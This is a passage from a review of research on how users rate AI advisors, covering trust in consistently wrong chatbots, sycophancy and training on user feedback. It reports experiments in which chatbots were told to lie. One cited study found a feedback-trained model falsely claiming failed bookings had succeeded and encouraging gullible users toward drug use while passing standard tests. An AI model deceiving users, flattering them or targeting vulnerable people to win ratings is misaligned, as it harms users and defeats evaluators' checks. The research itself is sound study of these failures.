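A rough calculation suggests that such suspicion could lower an average rating only slightly. Dividing the detection score for the neutral-sounding chatbot by the accuracy of those who suspected it suggests that about 10% of its users reported a bias. If everyone who reported a bias took two points off their benevolence rating on a seven-point scale, and nobody else changed theirs, the chatbot that promoted books openly would score about 0.25 points below the neutral-sounding one, and the chatbot that hid its intent about 0.1 points below. Expressing feelings raised the caring score of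 Al-Natour and colleagues' skincare advisor by more than either amount, so a developer could probably offset the loss by adding a few sympathetic sentences.

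## Do ratings fall when an advisor is wrong?

People mostly ask for advice on things they don't already know, and they may never find out whether it was right. Wrong answers should still be easier to notice than a hidden sponsor, because users can often look up the correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments with advisors whose accuracy ranged from perfect to zero. They preregistered their hypotheses and measured both whether participants followed the advice and how they rated the advisor afterwards.

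### Five conversations

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). Participants got about half right.

They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a chatbot based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for in each conversation and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations established its track record. An always-right advisor argued for the correct answer in all four, a mixed advisor in two, and an always-wrong advisor in none. Every advisor agreed with the participant's original answer in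 two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two.

In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The main measure of reliance was the share of participants who switched to its answer. This advice was right about half the time in Experiments 1 and 2 and always wrong in Experiment 3, so "always right" and "always wrong" describe only the first four conversations.

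The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never saw it. Experiment 3 left out the mixed advisor and randomly assigned its 420 students to see the correct answers or not. Some of these students saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer, with no conversation.

### Who followed the advice?

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

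| | Always right | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with outcome information | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with outcome information | 67% | (not tested) | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without | 38% | (not tested) | 48% |

Participants who had outcome information followed the always-right advisor far more often than the always-wrong one. Without that information, the advisor's record made no detectable difference to how often participants followed it. The apparent preference for the always-wrong advisor in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351).

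Reliance was lower in Experiment 3 because it was harder to change participants' minds on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants had felt unsure of their answer to this question, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In Experiment 3, they had answered it correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Without outcome information, almost half of them still gave up their correct answer on the advice of an advisor that had been wrong on all four earlier questions.

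Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models, and that seeing mistakes lowers this trust more than seeing successes raises it. Experiment 1 partly fits this. When the always-wrong advisor disagreed with participants, 56% accepted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. But people also seem to rely more on an advisor when they see it proved right. In Experiment 3, reliance on the always-right advisor was 29 percentage points higher with outcome information than without it, a large difference for groups of about 50 people.

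The one-line hints produced a similar pattern at lower rates. With outcome information, 25% of participants followed hints from a source that was always right, and 6% followed hints from one that was always wrong. Without outcome information, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn whose answers to follow without a conversation, provided that somebody tells them the correct answers afterwards. In lens model terms, they can treat the advisor's answer as a cue and learn how valid it is.

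### How participants rated the advisor

After the fifth conversation, participants rated the advisor on scales from 1 to 7. For the item labelled "reliable" in the paper, they rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in a real situation. This measures an intention to rely on the advisor as much as a belief about its competence. They also rated how often the advisor had said things that were wrong, with higher scores meaning more mistakes, which is closer to a competence rating.

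| Rating | Outcome information | Always right | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice | Yes (Experiment 1) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice | No (Experiment 2) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong | Yes (Experiment 1) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong | No (Experiment 2) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When participants had outcome information, they mostly rated the advisors as a developer would want. They gave the always-wrong advisor a much lower reliability score than the others, and their estimates of how often each advisor had been wrong followed the actual records.

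Oddly, though, the mixed advisor scored only 0.2 points below the always-right one for reliability. The fifth conversation may partly explain this. In the always-right group, 24 of the 40 participants in the main analysis had just heard the advisor argue for a wrong answer, and nearly all of them had accepted that answer before learning it was wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because Experiment 4 had a similar arrangement and found a much larger difference between chatbots with right and mixed records.

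Without outcome information, the reliability scores did not differ significantly. The always-right advisor still scored 0.6 points higher, and with 35 to 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real effect of that size. Participants correctly reported that the always-right advisor had been wrong less often, but they gave the same score to an advisor that was wrong half the time and one that was wrong every time. That score, 4.0, is the middle of the scale and the slider's starting position, so it may reflect ignorance more than judgement.

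Participants were not told the correct answers. One possibility Jones and colleagues raise is that they judged the advisor by how often they had accepted its answers. In the two early conversations where the advisor disagreed with them, participants in Experiment 2 accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. On average, they therefore still disagreed with the always-right advisor on about 0.3 questions and with the always-wrong advisor on about 0.9. If they counted each of these disagreements as a mistake by the advisor, they would have noticed fewer than one of the always-wrong advisor's four mistakes. They would then rate the always-wrong advisor lower, but by much less than they should.

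In Experiment 3, participants without outcome information rated the always-wrong chatbot as less persuasive and more likely to have had instructions to mislead them, but their estimates of how often it was wrong did not differ significantly from those for the always-right chatbot. Ratings carried some information about accuracy in both experiments, but on different items, so a developer could not have known in advance which item to trust. Ratings of the one-line hints did not differ significantly, which suggests that participants had picked up something from the conversations.

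### Low ratings and high reliance

In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them had followed its last piece of advice. An advisor that has failed four times out of four has only a one in six chance of being right next time, according to the Bayesian calculation for the reconnaissance robot. That is a good reason to choose the other answer when a question has two options.

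The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. Participants had little confidence in their own answers to the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also gave their ratings after learning whether the last piece of advice was right, so some had one more mistake to consider. Even so, 61% is significantly above chance. Participants seem to have given more weight to a fluent argument about the question at hand than to a poor record they knew about.

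Experiment 2 showed the opposite pattern, with a difference in ratings but none in reliance on the last piece of advice. Across the experiments, when ratings and behaviour gave different results, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the advisor's quality, which is a reason to ask people for their opinion. In Experiment 2, a company that counted only how often users accepted the last piece of advice would have seen almost no difference between an advisor that had been right in all four earlier conversations and one that had been wrong in all four. But acceptance did differ in those earlier conversations, so the company would have learned something from behaviour if it had counted them too.

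*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise language models' answers in real conversations, gives another reason not to substitute behaviour for ratings. Records of conversations show what users write next, but little about what they believe or later decide. A user who thanks a chatbot and leaves may have believed the answer or gone to check it elsewhere.

### Error or deception?

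GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked normally, so its wrong answers came from its instructions, not ignorance. Participants rated how likely each explanation was. The table shows their ratings in Experiment 1, where they knew which of GPT-4.5's answers were wrong.

| Explanation | Always right | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made errors or had incorrect information | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
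| It had instructions to argue for an incorrect answer | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The two scores rise together and are never more than 0.2 points apart. Participants could tell that an advisor was bad, but not why.

An advisor that guesses on two-option questions has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row wrong, whereas one instructed to mislead will get all four wrong. An unbroken run of mistakes is therefore evidence of intent to mislead, though not conclusive evidence. These questions often have counterintuitive answers, so an honest advisor that shared the usual misconceptions could also get them all wrong. Still, a careful user might have suspected the always-wrong advisor of deception noticeably more than of error.

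The survey may also have made the two explanations look more alike than they were in participants' minds. It presented them as separate items, and a participant could reasonably agree with both, since an advisor that argues for a wrong answer is also giving incorrect information. The consent form had warned everyone that the study involved some deception, which may be why even the always-right advisor scored 4.2 for having instructions to mislead.

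If users can't tell error from deception, a low rating does little to help a developer decide what to fix, because an advisor that lacks knowledge needs better data and one that pursues somebody else's goal needs a different goal. In Alarcon's lending game, players gave a clumsy partner low scores for benevolence as well as ability. The chatbot experiments suggest that people may also mistake deliberate deception for incompetence. Jones and colleagues worry that if a system were working against its users, they would see its false claims as innocent errors and not be careful enough.

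### Do human advisors get the same credit?

Experiment 4 compared a chatbot based on GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The researchers recruited American adults online, gave all the decision-makers outcome information, and did not say whether "the advisor" was a person. Half of the final advice was right, whatever the advisor's record.

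| | Human, mixed | Human, always right | GPT-5, mixed | GPT-5, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the fifth piece of advice | 45% | 51% | 55% | 90% |
| Rating: how often it was wrong | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Rating: would follow its advice | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Participants noticed when a human advisor had been right. When rating how often advisors had been wrong, they scored always-right humans almost as well as always-right chatbots. But a perfect record significantly increased reliability ratings and reliance only for the chatbot.

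This apparent favouritism towards machines may be partly reasonable, because the human advisors often had to defend answers they did not understand. When assigned a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One human advisor claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A right answer with a bad explanation gives users less reason to expect that the advisor will be right next time.

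Participants may also assume that software is more consistent than people, so its past performance better predicts its future performance. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the quality of the arguments. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the humans', and 94% of the people who talked to it correctly identified it as an AI system. Whichever explanation is right, a record of being correct raised the ratings more when it came with fluent explanations.

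### Noticing mistakes without outcome information

Participants had some ability to recognise a false claim on their own. In the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, the chatbots in the four experiments persuaded 82% of the people who disagreed with them when they argued for the correct answer, and 60% when they argued for the wrong one. In the fitted model, this gap was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point for people who were 50% confident. It came mainly from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it.

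The conversations contained relevant cues. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label 14 features of 3,563 conversations, and checked its labels against those of human coders. Chatbots used less mathematics and appealed less often to scientific principles when they argued for a wrong answer. GPT-4.5 also sometimes abandoned its position. Across all the experiments, chatbots did so in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one.

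A user who watched for these signs could have learned something about the advisor. But mathematics in an answer did not predict whether participants accepted it. They were more likely to accept answers that contained flattery or misleading statements, even after the researchers controlled for the other features. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so flattery may have accompanied acceptance without causing it.

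People who rejected an advisor's false claims also failed to conclude that it was unreliable. Without outcome information, participants in Experiments 2 and 3 often rejected the always-wrong advisor's early claims, then followed its last piece of advice as readily as others followed an always-right advisor's. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to judge the advisor by them.

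Older studies of human advice are more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisors' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. According to Jones and colleagues, participants in that research could also learn how good an advisor was without being told the correct answers. They estimated the years of historical events, and advisors gave them a date with a range around it. Anyone who knows a little history can see that an advisor who dates the American constitution to 1450, or offers a range of 900 years, is ignorant of the subject. A wrong answer to a two-option question is much weaker evidence of ignorance, and a chatbot can give plausible reasons for it.

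*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) examined whether people could also learn by giving more credit to advisors who agree with them when they feel confident. This works only if people tend to be right when they feel confident. Jones and colleagues prevented this by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers for discussion and having every advisor agree with exactly half of them. Their finding that track records had no effect without outcome information may not, then, apply to users who know a subject fairly well.

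The finding also comes from students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers and talked to a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and all five took place in one session. The older online sample in Experiment 4 always received outcome information, so nobody has tested whether those adults would have done better without it.

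In ordinary life, people seldom learn how advice turned out as promptly and clearly as participants did in these experiments. A job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. A poor investment may take years to show, and by then the user has probably already rated the conversation.

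## Is an advisor that agrees with the user rated as more honest and able?

A user who never learns the right answer can still compare the advisor's answer with their own. For example, a user who is fairly sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia has good reason to think less of an advisor that says Sydney.

This comparison works if the user is right more often than not and the advisor makes its mistakes independently of the user's. On a question with two options, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, then

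agreement = a·b + (1−a)·(1−b)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%, so the more accurate advisor agrees more often. If the user is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 44% and 48%, so the less accurate advisor agrees more often and looks better.

Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people also take their own confidence into account. If a user is 80% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor still has a 20% chance of being right. Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time is 90% sure on half of the questions and guesses on the rest. On the confident half, the better advisor agrees 74% of the time and the worse one 58%, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 8 across all questions. When the user guesses, both advisors agree half of the time, so the user can learn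 about them only from the questions on which the user feels confident.

### Advisors that share the user's mistakes

In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard the opinion of a virtual advisor with a photograph and a recorded voice, and could then revise their answer. One group heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other was not told whether individual answers were right. Participants regularly rated each advisor on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness.

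In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors' mistakes were independent of the participants'. Participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors that were right 80% of the time than to those that were right 60% of the time. They also preferred advisors whose confidence was a good predictor of their accuracy. Outcome information did not significantly change either effect. This suggests that people can learn who is competent without outcome information, although neither effect quite reached significance among the 23 people who received none.

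The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. The table shows how each advisor behaved over ten questions, of which the participant typically got seven right.

| Advisor | Agreed when the participant was right (of 7) | Agreed when the participant was wrong (of 3) | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
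| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The two advisors in the middle rows behaved identically when the participant was right. The inaccurate one agreed more often overall only because it shared most of the participant's mistakes, as an advisor with the same misconceptions or sources might.

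Without outcome information, participants put more trust in the advisors that agreed with them (generalised eta squared 0.18), and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. Pescetelli and Yeung found a similar result when they looked only at the question about how accurate each advisor was. With outcome information, accuracy had the larger effect (0.20), but agreement still raised trust (0.06).

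A third experiment tested the role of confidence. Its three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but at different times: one tended to agree when participants felt confident, one tended to agree when they felt unsure, and one agreed regardless of confidence. Without outcome information, participants gave the highest ratings to the advisor that tended to agree when they felt confident. It was rated significantly higher than the advisor that agreed regardless of confidence, but not significantly higher than the one that tended to agree when they felt unsure. With outcome information, participants rated the advisor that tended to agree when they felt unsure highest, and the one that tended to agree when they felt confident lowest. This was sensible, because people gain more from confirmation when they are in doubt.

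A sycophantic advisor, which tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is an extreme case of shared error. If a user is right 70% of the time, an advisor that repeats all their answers is also right 70% of the time, but its advice adds nothing. A user who counts every agreement as a correct answer will estimate its accuracy at 100%. If they instead score each of its answers by how likely they think it is to be right, the average will be the correct 70%. But the same method gives only about 60% for an independent advisor whose true accuracy is 80%, so the sycophant still looks better. A more careful user might notice that the sycophant agrees even with their guesses, while an independent advisor would contradict half of them.

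### Chatbots that take the user's side

Personal advice has no correct answer to check it against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves as a person in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the person's behaviour. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

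In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of the response and two kinds of trust. Performance trust covered whether the system was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust combined integrity and benevolence, with items such as "is truthful", "has integrity" and "has goodwill". The table gives the estimated advantage of the sycophantic reply, in points on scales that ran up to 7.

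| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants gave the chatbot that took their side higher scores for competence as well as for honesty and goodwill, and all of these differences were statistically significant. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

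The ratings are hardest to defend in the imagined conflicts, because the critical reply was closer to what the Reddit community had concluded. The live chat is a weaker test because its comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although the conflicts were ambiguous. Condemning everyone is no more honest than excusing everyone, so users may have been right to mark that chatbot down. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from users rewarding agreement and how much from users penalising condemnation.

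The effect of sycophancy on moral trust may also depend on tone. In the first experiment, some replies were warm and casual and others were machine-like. Sycophantic replies had an estimated advantage of 0.61 points in moral trust, but the interaction with tone was −0.57. If the first figure describes the machine-like replies, as is usual in such a regression, the advantage among warm replies was only about 0.04 points. The interaction was only just significant, so the result is tentative. If it is real, an advisor that criticises the user kindly can keep most of its moral trust, even when the criticism is unfounded.

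### Which chatbot seems biased?

Ratings of bias are the closest of these measures to a judgement of integrity. A chatbot that supports whatever the user already thinks is biased even when the user is right, because it would have supported the opposite view equally if the user had held it.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. The first experiment had 1,083 American participants. A control group talked about cats and dogs, and the rest discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o: one with no special instructions, one told to validate the participant's views, and one told to question them. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare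 as topics, along with newer models from three companies.

Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They were partly right about the disagreeable chatbots, which had instructions to oppose them whatever they believed. But the sycophantic chatbots had similar instructions to agree with them. People who think the facts support their view will naturally see an advisor that shares it as fair.

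The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of simple validation. The facts were the main reason participants' attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to a sycophantic chatbot as after talking to a non-sycophantic one. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, sycophancy made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Both effects were stronger among people who thought the source of the advice was objective.

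*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the choice of evidence people see. Users may find this bias hard to detect because every statement can be true. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers had to be even. Someone who suspects that the numbers must rise by two might see 6, 8, 10 and then 12, 14, 16. Both examples fit the guess as well as the real rule, so neither exposes the mistake. Participants who received random examples of the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot, whose examples also fit the rule.

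Perceived manipulation follows a similar pattern. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. Participants who thought their advisor was more sycophantic also tended to think it was less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisors.

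The scale for perceived sycophancy mostly measured agreement, with items such as "The advice was aligned with my initial opinion." It did not measure whether the agreement was sincere or deserved. This makes the correlation less surprising, since an advisor that endorses the user's plan is not visibly trying to change their mind. The correlation also doesn't show that agreement caused the better rating, because people who liked their advisor may have remembered more agreement.

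Participants in this experiment could not see relevant evidence about the chatbot's consistency. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was only £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. Adjusting advice to a client's wishes is not necessarily dishonest, but a participant might have wanted to know that the recommendation differed so much from the model's own choice. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations). Agreement was probably not the only reason, because ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons for its recommendations more often.

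### The same decision for different reasons

An advisor can also agree with a user's decision but not with the values behind it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated these two kinds of agreement in a study of 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas.

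One dilemma Park and colleagues use as an example is whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a user who puts family first, the three advisors might reply as follows.

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | It leaves you free for a bigger offer later |
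| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The money will help you care for your children |

In 40% of choices about which advisor they would ask, participants picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision. This was about 8 percentage points more often than the one that shared both, and 10 points more often than the one that shared only their decision. If people simply wanted agreement, the advisor that shared both should have been the most popular.

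Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from the values questionnaire, so an advisor that "disagreed" may sometimes have recommended what the participant would really have chosen. They also measured choices rather than ratings of honesty or ability. Still, the result suggests that people can welcome a different conclusion if it is based on something they care about. The critical replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments instead challenged users' views of their own behaviour, which is probably harder to accept.

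When participants considered using the advisors for new tasks, their preference shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the advisor that shared both and away from the one that shared only the reasons. They refused all three advisors 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time for acting on their behalf, so sharing a user's values was evidently not always enough for participants to let an advisor act for them.

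### Welcome support and obvious flattery

A high rating for an agreeable advisor can be justified, because some users want comfort more than a second opinion and a chatbot that comforts them has done what they asked. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, in which sycophantic AI immediately provided emotional and self-esteem support. The comparison was with a neutral AI system that presented several perspectives, so this benefit did not depend on a contrast with a hostile chatbot. A user could fairly give such a system a high score for support, but the same experience is much weaker evidence that its advice is accurate or honest. The paper's title also describes a longer-term harm that a rating after one conversation would miss.

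People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. The difference was 2.17 for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 for excitement, so participants were not just reacting to an enthusiastic tone.

Without such questions, users may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots that differed in sycophancy. Most could not tell the chatbots' response styles apart, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. Many of those who noticed a difference attributed it to their own knowledge or to how they had phrased their questions.

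Some users object to sycophancy in everyday use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about it in about 9% of the user discussions it analysed, including fears that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts. Other users said ChatGPT's validation had helped them. People who post about a chatbot's sycophancy have already noticed it, so the 9% figure does not show how many ordinary users would rate a chatbot lower for it.

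Many participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* also recalled chatbots outside the experiment contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with the user. Such reversals are relevant to judging a chatbot's integrity, but users see them only if they challenge an answer or change their minds during the conversation.

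## What happens when such ratings are used to train or rank AI systems?

If a user rates an agreeable chatbot too highly and a developer trains on that rating, the mistake also affects how the next version treats everyone else. How much this matters depends largely on whether the system can produce whatever led the user to rate it highly.

### From a rating to a changed model

Training often starts with comparisons. People pick the answer they prefer from two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r. The standard link between these scores and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

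P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose each half of the time. If A scores 1 point more than B, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points more, 88%.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes how the reward model learns to score answers. Each pair of answers adds a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training adjusts the model to minimize the total. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point less. The data don't record why someone chose an answer, so they are the same whether the person chose it for its accuracy or its friendliness.

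The last step is optimisation, which OpenAI does with reinforcement learning, according to its article *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The language model writes answers to a prompt. OpenAI scores them with one or more reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can measure correctness and safety as well as whether users like the answers.

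Companies can also train on the thumbs up or thumbs down that users give to single answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a method that doesn't need pairs of answers. It makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely, then collects feedback on the changed model and repeats.

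### A worked example

Suppose that users' ratings equal 0.4 × quality + 0.6 × warmth. These ratings are far from worthless, since a better advisor gets a higher score if its manner stays the same. Now suppose that training can raise quality by q points and warmth by w points, and that the cost of each change grows with its square, so every further improvement is harder than the last. Training then maximises

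0.4q + 0.6w − ½(c_q·q² + c_w·w²)

where c_q and c_w say how expensive each kind of change is. The best changes are q = 0.4/c_q and w = 0.6/c_w.

| Situation | Change in quality | Change in warmth | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and warmth are equally cheap (both costs are 1) | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Quality costs four times as much | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Quality costs four times as much, and each point of warmth removes half a point of quality | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

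When equal gains in quality and warmth take the same effort, training raises them in the ratio 2:3, the same as their weights in the rating. When a gain in quality takes four times as much effort as an equal gain in warmth, the ratio is 1:6. The second case is probably more realistic, because adding a sympathetic sentence is easier than getting more medical questions right.

In the last row, the system becomes worse while its rating improves. Effort put into quality still adds 0.1 points, but the extra warmth removes 0.2. Users notice the loss, so training adds less warmth than before, but they don't give it enough weight to stop the decline. With the values used here, quality starts to fall once each point of warmth removes about 0.2 points of quality.

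In real training, the effort needed for each further point on a feature does not follow such a simple curve. If it stayed constant, for instance, all of the effort would go into whichever feature raised the rating most per unit of effort.

### Which biases average out?

A user's skill can affect a rating, as the reconnaissance robot's benevolence scores suggest. But if a developer assigns users to two versions of an advisor at random, each version gets a similar mix of skilled and unskilled users. Suppose skill and luck together add a standard deviation of one point to individual ratings, and 10,000 people rate each version. Skill and luck will then typically make the two averages differ by about 0.014 points. The problem is more serious without random assignment, because if experienced users choose the newer version, their skill will look like an improvement in the advisor.

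Skill also does little harm in training as long as it is unrelated to what the system writes. A reward model can't predict it from the answers, so skill mostly adds noise.

Random assignment balances differences between users, but it does not remove the effects of qualities the system can produce, such as agreement, warmth, length and confident phrasing. If users reward agreement, the more agreeable version will get higher ratings from skilled and unskilled users alike. Collecting more ratings makes this worse in one respect, because the reward model estimates more precisely how much agreement raises ratings, and training can exploit it more reliably.

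A user's success is outside the advisor's control only if the advisor can't influence it or the user's belief about it. An advisor might steer people towards easier tasks or tell them that things have gone well. It may even be able to exploit a user characteristic that it can't change, if it can detect that characteristic and treat some users differently.

### Learning to make users feel successful

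Williams and colleagues found both effects when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

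A user who has just received a false booking confirmation feels successful and has no reason to complain yet. Their feedback therefore reflects that feeling, as it may have in the robot missions, but here the chatbot could create the feeling with one sentence. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

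In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and gave it a thumbs up for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could use clues in the conversation to decide which response would earn a thumbs up, but it could not make users gullible.

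A few gullible users would hardly affect the averages in a comparison of two advisors, but here, training on their ratings led the chatbot to treat similar users in harmful ways. The chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests did not contain the clues that triggered the behaviour.

A model has less opportunity for this kind of targeting when paid annotators rate its answers. It usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

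No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. They argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of users reward harmful behaviour, and they cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through training to mislead human evaluators. Their own experiment is good evidence of what training on flawed feedback can do, but not of how common such feedback is.

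### What do people reward?

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in language models' answers and a separate group rate the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The team then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded authoritative. They also thought uncertain answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, partly because uncertain answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

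Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. The correlation alone does not show a bias, because correct answers may also be more assertive. The errors that crowdworkers missed are better evidence of bias.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want from AI answers with what they score highly. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models from 1 to 100. The table shows how the score changed with each feature when the other measured features stayed the same. The estimates compare answers to the same prompt and adjust for which model wrote them.

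| Feature of the answer (increase of one standard deviation) | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

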